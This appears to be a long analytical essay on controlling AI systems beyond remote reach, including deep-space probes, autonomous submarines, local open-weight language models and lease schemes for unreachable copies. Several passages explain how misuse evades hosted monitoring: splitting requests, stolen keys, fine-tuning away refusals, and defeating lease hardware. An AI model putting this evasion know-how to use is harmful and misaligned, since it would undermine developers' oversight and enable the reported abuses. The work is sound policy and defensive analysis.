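This lesson readily applies to AI models on remote machines. A faulty update can break the channel needed to repair it. A machine that reloads its old model unless someone confirms the new one within a day would undo such an update without help, provided the update can't also disable the reload.

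Voyager 1 has returned no data since November 14, 2026, only its carrier, the plain radio wave that normally has data encoded on it. The carrier's arrival on Earth shows that the probe is still pointing the right way and has a working transmitter, according to Jspace News. NASA deliberately used similarly limited monitoring on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998, which could summarise its health with one of four tones. One tone meant that it needed no help, and another that its operators should make contact within a few days, according to *Deep Space 1*. A choice of four tones conveys two bits of information. A drone could send as little, although any transmission can give away its position.

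"We can't do anything fast," Voyager's project manager, Suzanne Dodd, said in *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026). *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Voyager 1's communication fault was still present at NASA's November 27 update. A similar fault took engineers from November 2023 to June 2024 to fix. They could take seven months because the probe stays on course even without contact from Earth.

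### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

A command sequence works only while events follow the plan. In May 1999, NASA let AI software called Remote Agent run part of the Deep Space 1 probe without a command sequence. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how controllers gave the software goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours and spending an hour a day calculating the probe's orbit. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive program carried it out. A third program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify which part had failed and how to get around the failure.

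The experiment began on May 17. The planner spent longer searching for a plan than it had in a supposedly identical test on the ground the day before. The probe's file of target asteroids turned out to differ from the one on the ground. The software still found a good plan, and it later made a new one when the team simulated a stuck camera switch.

The next morning, controllers noticed that the software hadn't switched off the engine on time. Both the probe and the software seemed healthy, but the software had stopped carrying out its plan. Remote Agent also accepted simple, direct commands, which controllers used to collect more information before ending the experiment.

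By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time, and the code lacked a lock to keep them from interfering with each other. If the wrong one got ahead, they would deadlock, each waiting forever for the other. The same race had gone well thousands of times on the ground. By the formula for clean trials, 3,000 of them would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 only if the timing in space matched the timing on the ground, so either the timing differed or the team was very unlucky.

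People could rescue the experiment because the fault did its damage slowly. An ion engine pushes so gently that an extra hour of thrust would have changed the probe's speed by less than 1 metre per second. A deadlock in software steering a drone toward a wall would leave no time for diagnosis.

The team wrote a patch and, in about ten hours overnight, designed and tested a six-hour run to cover what remained. The mission's managers approved the run but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough. They thought the deadlock was unlikely to recur, partly because of the ground tests, though those tests had missed it the first time. The gamble was still reasonable because the team had a procedure ready if it did recur. A drone crew that expects to lose its link would have to choose between a known flaw and an untested fix without such a procedure to fall back on.

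In the second run, on May 21, a lost message left the software with incorrect information about the state of the engine. The error caused no harm, and Remote Agent met all its test objectives. Bernard and colleagues concluded that developers should mathematically verify the core program that every mission would reuse. Most of their testing had focused on the description of this spacecraft.

One of their test methods deserves wider use. The software might have had to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day experiment. The team could not test them all, so it worked out 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests exposed two more bugs. Testers of a drone's lost-link rules could do the same by cutting the link just before and just after each change in the mission, such as when the software locks on to a target.

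### Machines that choose where to look and drive

Since then, NASA has given its Mars rovers more freedom, mostly in decisions where a mistake would do little harm. AEGIS, which the rover Opportunity first used in 2010, picks rocks to examine. It finds the outlines of rocks in a picture, ranks them by features scientists have chosen, such as size or brightness, and points an instrument at the best one. Without it, a rover that reaches a new place has to send pictures to Earth and wait for instructions. In 2017, Raymond Francis and colleagues reported that 93 percent of the time, AEGIS on the rover Curiosity hit the kind of rock scientists wanted, compared with the 24 percent they expected from aiming blindly.

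AutoNav drives the rover by building a map of the ground ahead from pairs of pictures, checking whether the rover would fit safely along each of many possible paths, and choosing the best one. If it finds no safe path, the rover stops and waits for its human operators. Vandi Verma and colleagues reported in 2023 that AutoNav had evaluated 88 percent of the 17.7 km that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was 699.9 m. This performance depends on the rover being able to stop at any time.

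On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance followed routes planned with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a path of roughly 400 m through a field of rocks. Claude ran on Earth, so this was not a test of an onboard model. Claude analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and marked the waypoints where the rover takes up new instructions, a job human planners had done for 28 years.

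Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. On Mars, the rover evaluated possible paths between waypoints itself, and drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second. The engineers therefore only had to check two routes, rather than trust Claude's judgement in general.

An army could check a drone's plan in the same way before launch, using a model far too large to run on the drone. Martian terrain hardly changes between the check and the drive, but a battlefield can change before the drone arrives, so on Earth the method works best for the fixed parts of a mission, such as a route around hills and power lines.

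Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's exploration office, wants intelligent systems on board rovers, helicopters and drones. People on Earth could then no longer inspect each plan. A rover would need an onboard system to reject bad routes, which AutoNav already does in part.

Satellites near Earth have hardly any signal delay, but many are out of range of a ground station for much of each orbit, and they pass over their targets quickly. In July 2025, JPL tested software called Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the satellite tilts forward and photographs the ground up to 500 km ahead. An onboard model finds the clouds, and planning software picks a clear view. The satellite then tilts back and takes the picture, or skips it if everything is overcast.

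At 7.5 km per second, the satellite covers 500 km in 67 seconds. Asking a person would take up most of that time, even with a ground station in view. Clouds spoil up to two-thirds of such pictures, so even imperfect software is useful, and its worst likely mistake is a missed photograph. JPL plans to look for storms next, and later for fires and volcanic eruptions. JPL (2025) also wants satellites to alert one another, so that one could photograph an event another had spotted. A false alarm could then waste several satellites' time without hurting anyone.

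Language models have also run in orbit. In April 2025, Booz Allen and Meta announced that a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 was running on the International Space Station, where it could help astronauts search technical documents without a connection to Earth. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, and used it to run Google's Gemma. Neither model flew its spacecraft. The station's crew can switch off a computer, and Starcloud's operators could reach their satellite by radio. Being in orbit made the hardware harder to repair but did little to reduce remote override.

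### Sound instead of radio

Seawater absorbs most radio signals, so submarines and their ships exchange data by sound. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a signal takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km. That delay is short compared with the delay from Mars, but the low data rate is a much bigger problem. At 1 kilobit per second, a realistic rate over such a distance, a 1-megabyte picture takes 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, to send. A submarine moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 12 km in that time and possibly be out of range. NASA's Mars orbiters can send data home at around 1 megabit per second, so the same picture would take 8 seconds to transmit, plus the signal delay.

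A submarine's operators receive data much sooner than Mars controllers do, but far less of it. They can still intervene, because a 100-bit stop order takes a tenth of a second to send and arrives within 7 seconds. But they have to decide whether to intervene from short reports of position, depth and battery level. If an onboard model has mistaken a rock for a mine, its "mine found" report will look normal to them.

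Higher acoustic frequencies carry more data, but seawater absorbs them sooner, so operators have to choose between range and data rate. Echoes from the surface and the seabed also distort the signal. Operators can't do much about either problem, and they can't communicate with most civilian vehicles beyond a few tens of kilometres.

An uncrewed submarine in open water usually surfaces when something goes wrong. Many carry an abort weight held in place by an electromagnet. When the computer detects a serious fault, it cuts the current and the weight falls off. The vehicle is then lighter than the water it displaces, so it floats to the surface and sends its position by satellite. Because a power failure also releases the weight, this method works even when the computer has failed, and it is about as dependable as any way of stopping a machine that is out of contact.

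### Under the ice

An undersea vehicle can't surface in an emergency if it is below an ice shelf, a floating sheet of ice that can be hundreds of metres thick. If it drops its ballast weight, it rises until the ice stops it, and there it can't reach a satellite and no ship can get to it. The only safe response is to travel back to open water, which requires working motors, navigation and power, the parts most likely to have caused the emergency.

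British scientists lost Autosub2 beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in February 2005. An inquiry couldn't settle on one cause, but found that the most likely explanations were a loss of power or an abort, possibly after the vehicle's internal network failed. If the vehicle aborted its mission, a rule that protects it in open water helped trap it under the ice.

Before sending its successor, Autosub3, under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009, the scientists wanted to know how likely they were to lose it. They couldn't get the answer by counting losses, because Autosub3 hadn't been lost. Mario Brito, Gwyn Griffiths and Peter Challenor instead took 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history and asked eight experts how likely each would have been to destroy it in a given environment. They then estimated the chance of surviving a mission of distance *d* as:

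S(d) = Π (1 − pᵢ / nᵢ)

The product covers every fault that occurred before distance *d*. Here pᵢ is the experts' estimate of the probability that fault *i* causes a loss, and nᵢ is the number of past missions that reached the distance where that fault occurred.

Suppose 20 missions reached 10 km, and on one of them the compass failed there. In open water, where a ship can pick the vehicle up, the experts might put the chance of losing it at 1 percent, so the fault multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9995. Under an ice shelf they might put it at 40 percent, which makes the factor 0.98. Ten such faults would make the risk of loss 0.5 percent in open water and 18 percent under the ice, although the vehicle's fault record is the same.

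The method also shows the value of a trial run just before the mission. Suppose the estimated chance of survival is 94 percent at 10 km and 85 percent at 70 km. If the vehicle travels the first 10 km beside its ship, the crew can recover it if a fault occurs. The risk of loss over the remaining 60 km is then 1 − 0.85/0.94, or about 10 percent instead of 15 percent.

Autosub3 completed six missions under the glacier, covering about 510 km in all, and returned each time. The missions were a success for the science but weak evidence about the risk, because six missions without a loss rule out only a loss rate above 39 percent per mission. The experts' estimates were also guesses, but they were better than treating every recovered vehicle as proof that nothing serious had happened.

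This may be the most useful method in this section for military testers. During supervised flights, they could record each time a pilot steps in and ask experts what the drone would have done otherwise. A flight that succeeded only because the pilot stepped in would then count partly as a failure when testers assess whether the drone can fly alone. The estimates still wouldn't account for anything an enemy does that didn't happen in the tests, which the scientists didn't have to consider because Autosub3 faced no enemy under the ice.

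### Navies that choose silence

A naval submarine has all the problems of a scientific one, and it must also avoid detection by an enemy. Sending data by sound can reveal its position, and raising an antenna above the surface exposes it to radar and cameras, so its operators may choose not to use a working link. Small mine-hunting drones can surface often enough for crews to load new models, as in the Navy's AMMO project, but each contact risks exposing a large vehicle on a secret mission.

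Boeing builds the US Navy's Orca, which is about 26 m long and which the Navy planned to use first for laying mines. Its prototype, Echo Voyager, has an advertised range of 6,500 nautical miles, or about 90 days at 3 knots. Australia's Ghost Shark, from the American company Anduril, is meant for long-range surveillance and strikes. In September 2025 the Australian government announced a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of them. There is little public information about how much either vehicle may decide without human input when it is out of contact.

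Orca's operators have one regular opportunity to reach the vehicle, when it comes up to recharge. Echo Voyager can travel about 150 nautical miles on its batteries before it has to run its generator, which needs air. At 3 knots, it comes up about every 50 hours. If it checks for messages only then, an order sent at a random moment waits 25 hours on average, slightly longer than an order takes to reach Voyager 1. The vehicle would travel about 140 km in those 25 hours.

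An undersea vehicle's navigation becomes less accurate the longer it stays submerged. Good systems that use sonar to track the seabed accumulate an error of about 0.1 percent of the distance travelled, or roughly 280 m over 150 nautical miles, and more where the seabed is out of range. A satellite fix would correct the error, but the vehicle has to expose an antenna to get one. An error of 280 m is a nuisance in a survey, but it could cause a vehicle laying mines beside a shipping lane to place some of them in the lane.

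The space agencies' main remedy, stopping to wait for help, is also much less effective for undersea vehicles. A spacecraft in safe mode can often draw power from the Sun for weeks, and nobody is looking for it. A submarine that lies on the seabed uses up its batteries and may be found. If it surfaces, someone may take it, as a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider near the Philippines in December 2016. China returned the glider within days, but in a war it would have had no reason to do so and could have studied any AI model on board.

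As with drones, designers can still limit what an armed submarine may do after it misses a scheduled contact. It could be allowed to keep navigating and avoiding collisions but not to attack or lay mines. An enemy could exploit this by making it too dangerous for the submarine to surface, much as jamming can make a drone return home. The navy would lose some opportunities to attack, but that seems acceptable when an order to cease fire might take two days to arrive.

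Navies can also send orders without requiring a reply. Very low-frequency radio penetrates a few tens of metres of seawater, and crewed submarines already receive short messages this way on long trailing antennas. An uncrewed submarine with such an antenna could listen without revealing itself. Its operators could recall it whenever it was near enough to the surface, but they wouldn't know whether it had received the order until it next made contact or returned.

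## Language models that run on local devices

A company that publishes a language model's weights cannot override the copies remotely, because users run the whole system on their own computers without the company's involvement. Distance and jamming are not the cause. The company may never learn who has a copy, whereas a navy can expect its submarine to come home, where staff can read the logs and change the software.

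### One request, two paths

Someone who asks a chatbot for a program that collects the passwords saved in a web browser might be a technician moving an employee to a new laptop, or a thief.

A company that hosts its model typically has several chances to catch misuse. The user needs an account, which gives the company an email address, a phone number or payment details. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise prohibited requests, checks the message. The main model may also refuse, as its developer trained it to do. If it answers, another classifier can check the answer and cut it off. The company logs the exchange, and its analysts later search the logs for patterns across days and accounts. If they find abuse, they can ban the account and adjust the classifiers or the model for everyone.

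To run a language model on a laptop, the user downloads a file of weights and opens it in a runtime, the program that does the calculations. The runtime takes the user's request and produces an answer.

| Check in a hosted service | What it can catch | With a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Banned users, excluded countries | Gone |
| Input filter | Openly harmful requests | Gone, unless the user installs one |
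| The model's own refusal | Requests it learned to refuse | Still there, but the user can train it away |
| Output filter | Harmful answers to innocent-looking requests | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Log | Nothing by itself, but it preserves evidence | On the user's computer, if anywhere |
| Later analysis | Projects split into harmless-looking pieces | Gone |
| Ban or patch | Repeated abuse by the same person, or the same trick by others | Gone |

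A business that offers a local model to its customers has good reasons to install filters, which some developers publish, but a thief has no reason to use them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building spying tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks.

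If a filter flags only 2 percent of such disguised requests, the chance that it flags at least one of 200 is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98 percent. If the user spreads those requests evenly over 20 accounts, the chance for each account falls to 18 percent, so most of the accounts would escape detection unless analysts can link them. These figures overstate the filter's performance because they assume that flags are independent, when in practice someone who finds a wording that works will keep using it. But if the user runs a local copy of the model, the company has no requests to analyse.

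### Three arrangements that people call local

Open-weight models leave the developer with the least control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes them from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. The distinction matters to people who want to study or rebuild a model, but the developer has given away the weights in both cases.

Open-weight models don't have to run on local devices. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a US service provider's computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant built this way handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Alibaba couldn't cut off Airbnb's access, although the service provider presumably could. Alibaba also has no contract to enforce, because Airbnb hasn't paid a Chinese developer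 or maintained a commercial agreement with one.

Apple and Google put their own small models on phones and continue to manage them. In 2025, Apple described a model with about 3 billion parameters stored at 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 GB. Google's Gemini Nano runs on Android through a system service that downloads and updates the model for all the apps that use it. Both companies can replace or withdraw a model the next time the phone connects, but they have deliberately given up most monitoring by designing these systems to keep prompts on the device.

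Apple sends harder requests to its own servers. It says the servers delete the data after answering and that its staff can't see it. Hosting a model makes monitoring possible, but the host can choose not to monitor.

Vendors don't have complete control over models on phones either. A user can keep an old version by leaving the phone offline, but the phone is then of little use for anything else. In 2024, people extracted Gemini Nano from a test version of Google's Chrome browser and posted the weights online, making it an unofficial open-weight model.

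Governments and banks often want a stronger closed model without letting their data leave their own networks, so the vendor installs the model inside the customer's isolated network. In May 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on a network for US intelligence agencies that had no connection to the internet, and Google sells Gemini for customers' own air-gapped data centres. Anthropic's statements to the appeals court describe a similar arrangement for Claude on classified networks. The customer holds the logs and decides when to install updates. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the vendor knows who has the copy and normally tries to stop the customer from making more, for example by encrypting the weights.

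| Arrangement | Who can monitor | Who can update | Who can revoke | What reconnecting restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight copy | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Nobody, for all copies | Nothing for the developer |
| Vendor-managed model on a phone or laptop | The user, and the vendor very little | The vendor | The vendor | Update and revocation |
| Closed model in an isolated network | The customer | The vendor, if the customer agrees | The customer, and the vendor mainly through its contract | Only what the customer has agreed to |

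The table leaves out intervention because in all three cases a person at the machine can stop an answer, while the developer usually can't.

### What fits on which machine

Memory largely determines which devices can run a model. The next table assumes that each weight takes 4.5 bits, as in common 4-bit formats, and that half the memory stays free for other programs and the text the model is processing.

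| Machine | Memory | Largest model | A model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 12 GB | 11 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Laptop | 32 GB | 28 billion | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b |
| Top-end laptop | 128 GB | 114 billion | Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air |
| Server with eight data-centre chips | 1,536 GB | 1.4 trillion | Amazon Ergo |

Phone makers choose models much smaller than the maximum sizes in the table, because a large model drains the battery and crowds out other apps. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz. At 4.5 bits per parameter, its weights alone would take 1,575 GB, more memory than the whole server has.

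Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who want to use the best open models have to rent computing power or buy access from a hosting company. This restores a little of the control that the developer lost, because the hosting company has the customer's account and payment details and can stop the service, even if it never reads the model's output. A thief who runs a model on a good laptop avoids the hosting company but has to use a weaker model.

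### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points.

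This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, so launch-day figures understate the usual lag. These figures also vary too much to show a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

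Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its figure puts open models further behind than Raschka's does.

The gap also depends on the type of test. Open-weight models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, according to *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 of them. Developers can tune a model, intentionally or not, to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese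 company Zhipu.

The chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party think this gap is no longer safe. In the foreword to their November 2026 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they cite an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Five months is close to Barry's six or seven, so the two sources mostly agree on the facts. Neither settles how much defenders can fix in half a year.

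All these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Models that fit on home computers are even further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model that could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

For some months after a new AI ability appears, people can use it only through a company that may be monitoring them. After that, anyone who can pay for a large server can use it without being monitored, and people with ordinary computers can do the same later.

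### Businesses that use them

Companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to the House report summarised in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Escaping monitoring is therefore not the main reason companies choose open-weight models. The report's examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

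The chairmen compare these models to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They warn that removing the models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers may not know which model it contains. This would make a recall very hard to complete, even for a government with authority over every company involved.

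The comparison with Huawei seems too pessimistic for a company that knows which model it uses, though it is more apt for companies that don't. A company that knows can replace the model without sending anyone up a cell tower, and the chairmen's own foreword describes the replacement as months of work.

### What hosted monitoring has caught

Reports from AI companies about abuse of their services give some idea of what a developer can't see once a model runs elsewhere. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The total number of such bans was higher because the analysis included only accounts with enough detail about what the user had done.

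About two-thirds of these users used Claude to help develop malware. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Guru and colleagues used the results to improve Anthropic's classifiers. The company's most capable models now also have filters that block individual requests for things like ransomware in real time.

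Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several weapons projects. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. The safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and didn't need Claude.

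A small Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The design included a small onboard language model to choose between attacking, observing and returning, and it could select people as targets without human approval. The team had tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic banned the team's accounts, which cut off Claude's help with programming, but it had no way to reach the code the team already had.

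The case from Mali shows this limit most clearly. A consultant, probably based in the capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. It can write a file on the owner of any number without requiring a court order from the officer. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the design work. But the finished platform runs on local models on the customer's premises, so the ban didn't affect it. If the consultant had also used a local model for the programming, Anthropic would probably never have learned about the platform.

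Hosted monitoring can also reveal more than the abuse that prompted the investigation. In August 2026, OpenAI was investigating AI-written social media posts when it found a fake institute with copied academic papers and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). In October it banned accounts linked to two more campaigns, one of which had recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

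These reports can't show what share of abuse the companies catch, because they count only the people who were caught. Both companies also choose which cases to publish and benefit from looking vigilant. Some of the cases also show weaknesses. In one, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity looked like the customers' own.

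Some abuse can still be detected without hosted monitoring, because fake articles, phishing emails and break-ins leave traces whichever model helped with them. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators who had been studying the radio station it used. But investigators usually find such traces after the harm has begun, whereas Anthropic stopped several influence campaigns before they had much of an audience.

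### How long refusals last

Once the other checks are gone, the model's trained refusals are the only safeguard in the file. Compression can weaken them by accident, but further training is a more dependable way to remove them deliberately. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training that cut the largest Llama 2 chat model's refusal rate to about 1 percent on two tests.

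The House chairmen put the cost of altering Zhipu's much larger model at a few thousand dollars of computing, which is little compared with the price of a server to run it. Only one person has to pay this, since they can post the altered weights for others to download.

Developers can make safeguards more durable by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing material instead of just removing its refusals. But a user can still paste some of that information into the prompt, and a general ability such as programming is hard to leave out without making the model worse for everyone else.

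When someone discovers a new way around a hosted model's refusals, the company can patch the model for all users at once. If the developer of an open-weight model releases a patched version, people who want to use the loophole will keep the old one.

### Reasons to run a model locally

Most people who use a local model have legitimate reasons. A lawyer can ask about a client's documents, or a journalist about a source's, without sending them to another company. With a hosted service, they have to trust that company's promises, its security and the courts it answers to. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case that didn't involve most of them.

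Monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a filter flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, someone who makes 200 has an 18 percent chance of being flagged at least once, and an employee may then read the conversation. That would be a nuisance for most users, but it could be dangerous for a dissident whose government can access the provider's records.

But a local model protects the privacy of whoever runs it, who may not be the person the data describes. In Mali, a local model hid the intelligence service's work from an AI company but did not protect the privacy of the owners of the 25 million SIM cards. Monitoring can threaten or help such people, depending on who holds the logs. Anthropic's logs, for example, helped it find and ban Chinese and Iranian users who were profiling dissidents.

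The benefits are more straightforward where there is no network. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. They could not use a hosted model, even one with far better safeguards. However, they also cannot check the answer elsewhere, which is why Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider fluent but unsupported answers most dangerous offline.

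Some communities want a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Its licence leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. The speed limit on Starshield terminals, which stopped Ukrainian attacks, shows why a government would want its own copy of a model it depends on.

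That independence applies only to the version already downloaded. The House chairmen report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Airbnb could keep running its current version of Qwen, but it might have to look elsewhere for a better model.

Running a model locally also moves the security work to the user. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that the main threat to connected systems is outsiders stealing data over the network, while isolated systems are more at risk from insiders, memory sticks and tampered updates. Malicious model files have already got past the scanners on sites that distribute models. A village clinic probably has no staff who can deal with these threats, though a large hospital may.

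### Would the misuse happen anyway?

A common defence of open weights is that people who misuse a local model could do the same harm without it, by searching the web, hiring someone or using a different model.

Anthropic's cases partly support this. None of the hacking operations in its report depended on a technique new to defenders, and the weapons developers already had hardware and expertise. But the amount of labour required changed a great deal. Working alone, the activist with the stolen keys broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of personal data. The activist used Claude rather than a local model, but the account check had failed, so the case gives a fair idea of what one person could do with an open-weight model of similar ability.

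Suppose 100 people attempt an attack. Ten would succeed without AI, and 30 would succeed with a local model. The defence that these attacks would have happened anyway is right about ten of the successes and wrong about the other 20. If another 100 people try because the attack has become easier, there will be 60 successes, only ten of which would have happened without AI. Nobody has reliable numbers like these for real attacks, which is one reason the argument remains unresolved.

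Making an attack faster and cheaper can matter even if the attack was already possible. When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it before users have installed the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A skilled researcher could have done the same work, but browser makers have been able to rely on such researchers being few, busy and expensive.

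The defence is stronger for a developer deciding whether to release one more model, because the new release adds little if equally capable weights are already available. However, every developer can make that argument by pointing to the others, and it doesn't work for the first developer to release a model that capable.

The argument that local language models give attackers little help is strongest for the small models that run on phones, which offer little beyond what a search engine does. It weakens as local models improve, because their help is measured against what a person could do unaided, and people aren't improving nearly as fast.

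## Limiting copies that nobody can reach

A company can stop a model on its own servers with one command, but that command has no effect on a copy inside a submerged vehicle or on a laptop whose owner doesn't want to comply. To limit such copies, the maker has to set them up in advance to run on a lease, which means they stop on a certain date unless someone renews their permission to run.

### How a lease works

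*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for computers that share a file server. Each computer keeps its own copy of the files it has read so that it doesn't have to fetch them again. Before anyone changes a file, the server needs agreement from every computer with a copy, so that none of them keeps using an outdated version. If one of those computers has crashed, the server could wait forever. Under a lease, each copy is valid only for a short term, such as 10 seconds, and a computer that still needs the file has to renew its lease. The server never has to wait longer than one term, because by then the unreachable computer's copy has expired.

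This works only if the computers' clocks nearly agree and every computer follows the rule. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers computers that crash or lose contact, but not ones that break the rule. It is fair to assume that every computer will follow the rule in an office, but this is a poor assumption for a captured drone because its captors want it to keep working.

Suppose a survey submarine carries a model with a 30-day lease, renewed in port. If the developer withdraws the model just after the submarine leaves, the submarine can keep using it for up to 30 days. If the submarine stays silent for 45 days, it loses the model on day 30, even if nobody wanted to withdraw it.

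| Lease | Longest a withdrawn model can run | Time without the model in a 45-day silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 44 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 38 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | None |

The length of the lease sets both the longest time a withdrawn model can keep running and the longest time a healthy machine can operate without contact, so improving one worsens the other. Matching the lease to the voyage helps a little. A submarine due back in 45 days could get a 50-day lease, but an enemy who captured it on the second day would then have a working model for about seven weeks.

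Renewals are easy to send because a device number, a new date and a digital signature fit in about 100 bytes, or 800 bits. An acoustic link at 1 kilobit per second could carry that in less than a second, and very low-frequency radio at 100 bits per second would take 8 seconds. A submarine could therefore renew its lease just by listening, but a navy that renews the lease without hearing back can't be sure who has the submarine.

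A lease stops a model only when it expires, so a 30-day lease doesn't let operators intervene in a bad decision on day 3. Designers also have to decide what should still work after the lease expires. A submarine shouldn't lose its steering 300 metres down, so the simple controller that brings it home should run without a lease. Before launching an attack drone, the crew could issue a one-hour lease. The drone would have time to finish its mission, but an enemy who found it intact couldn't use its model the next day.

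### Enforcing a lease on a captured machine

Anyone who holds the machine can edit an expiry date in an ordinary file, or replace the program that checks it. Enforcing the date takes several parts that work together:

1. The maker encrypts the weights, so the file is useless without a key.
2. Secure hardware, a part of the chip that ordinary software can't read, stores the key and releases it only to approved software while the lease lasts.
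3. A trusted clock determines when the lease has run out.
4. To renew, the hardware sends an attestation, a signed report of which chip it is and what software it is running.
5. The issuer checks the report and signs a new expiry date with a renewal key. The device checks the signature as it does for signed updates.

| Part | What an opponent with the device can try | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|
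| Encrypted weights | Copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs | A permanent copy without a lease |
| Secure hardware | Extract the key from the chip | The same |
| Trusted clock | Cut its power or feed it a false date | A lease that never ends |
| Attestation | Steal the key that signs the reports | Renewals for altered software |
| Renewal key | Nothing on the device, since the issuer keeps the key | A thief who gets it from the issuer can renew every device |

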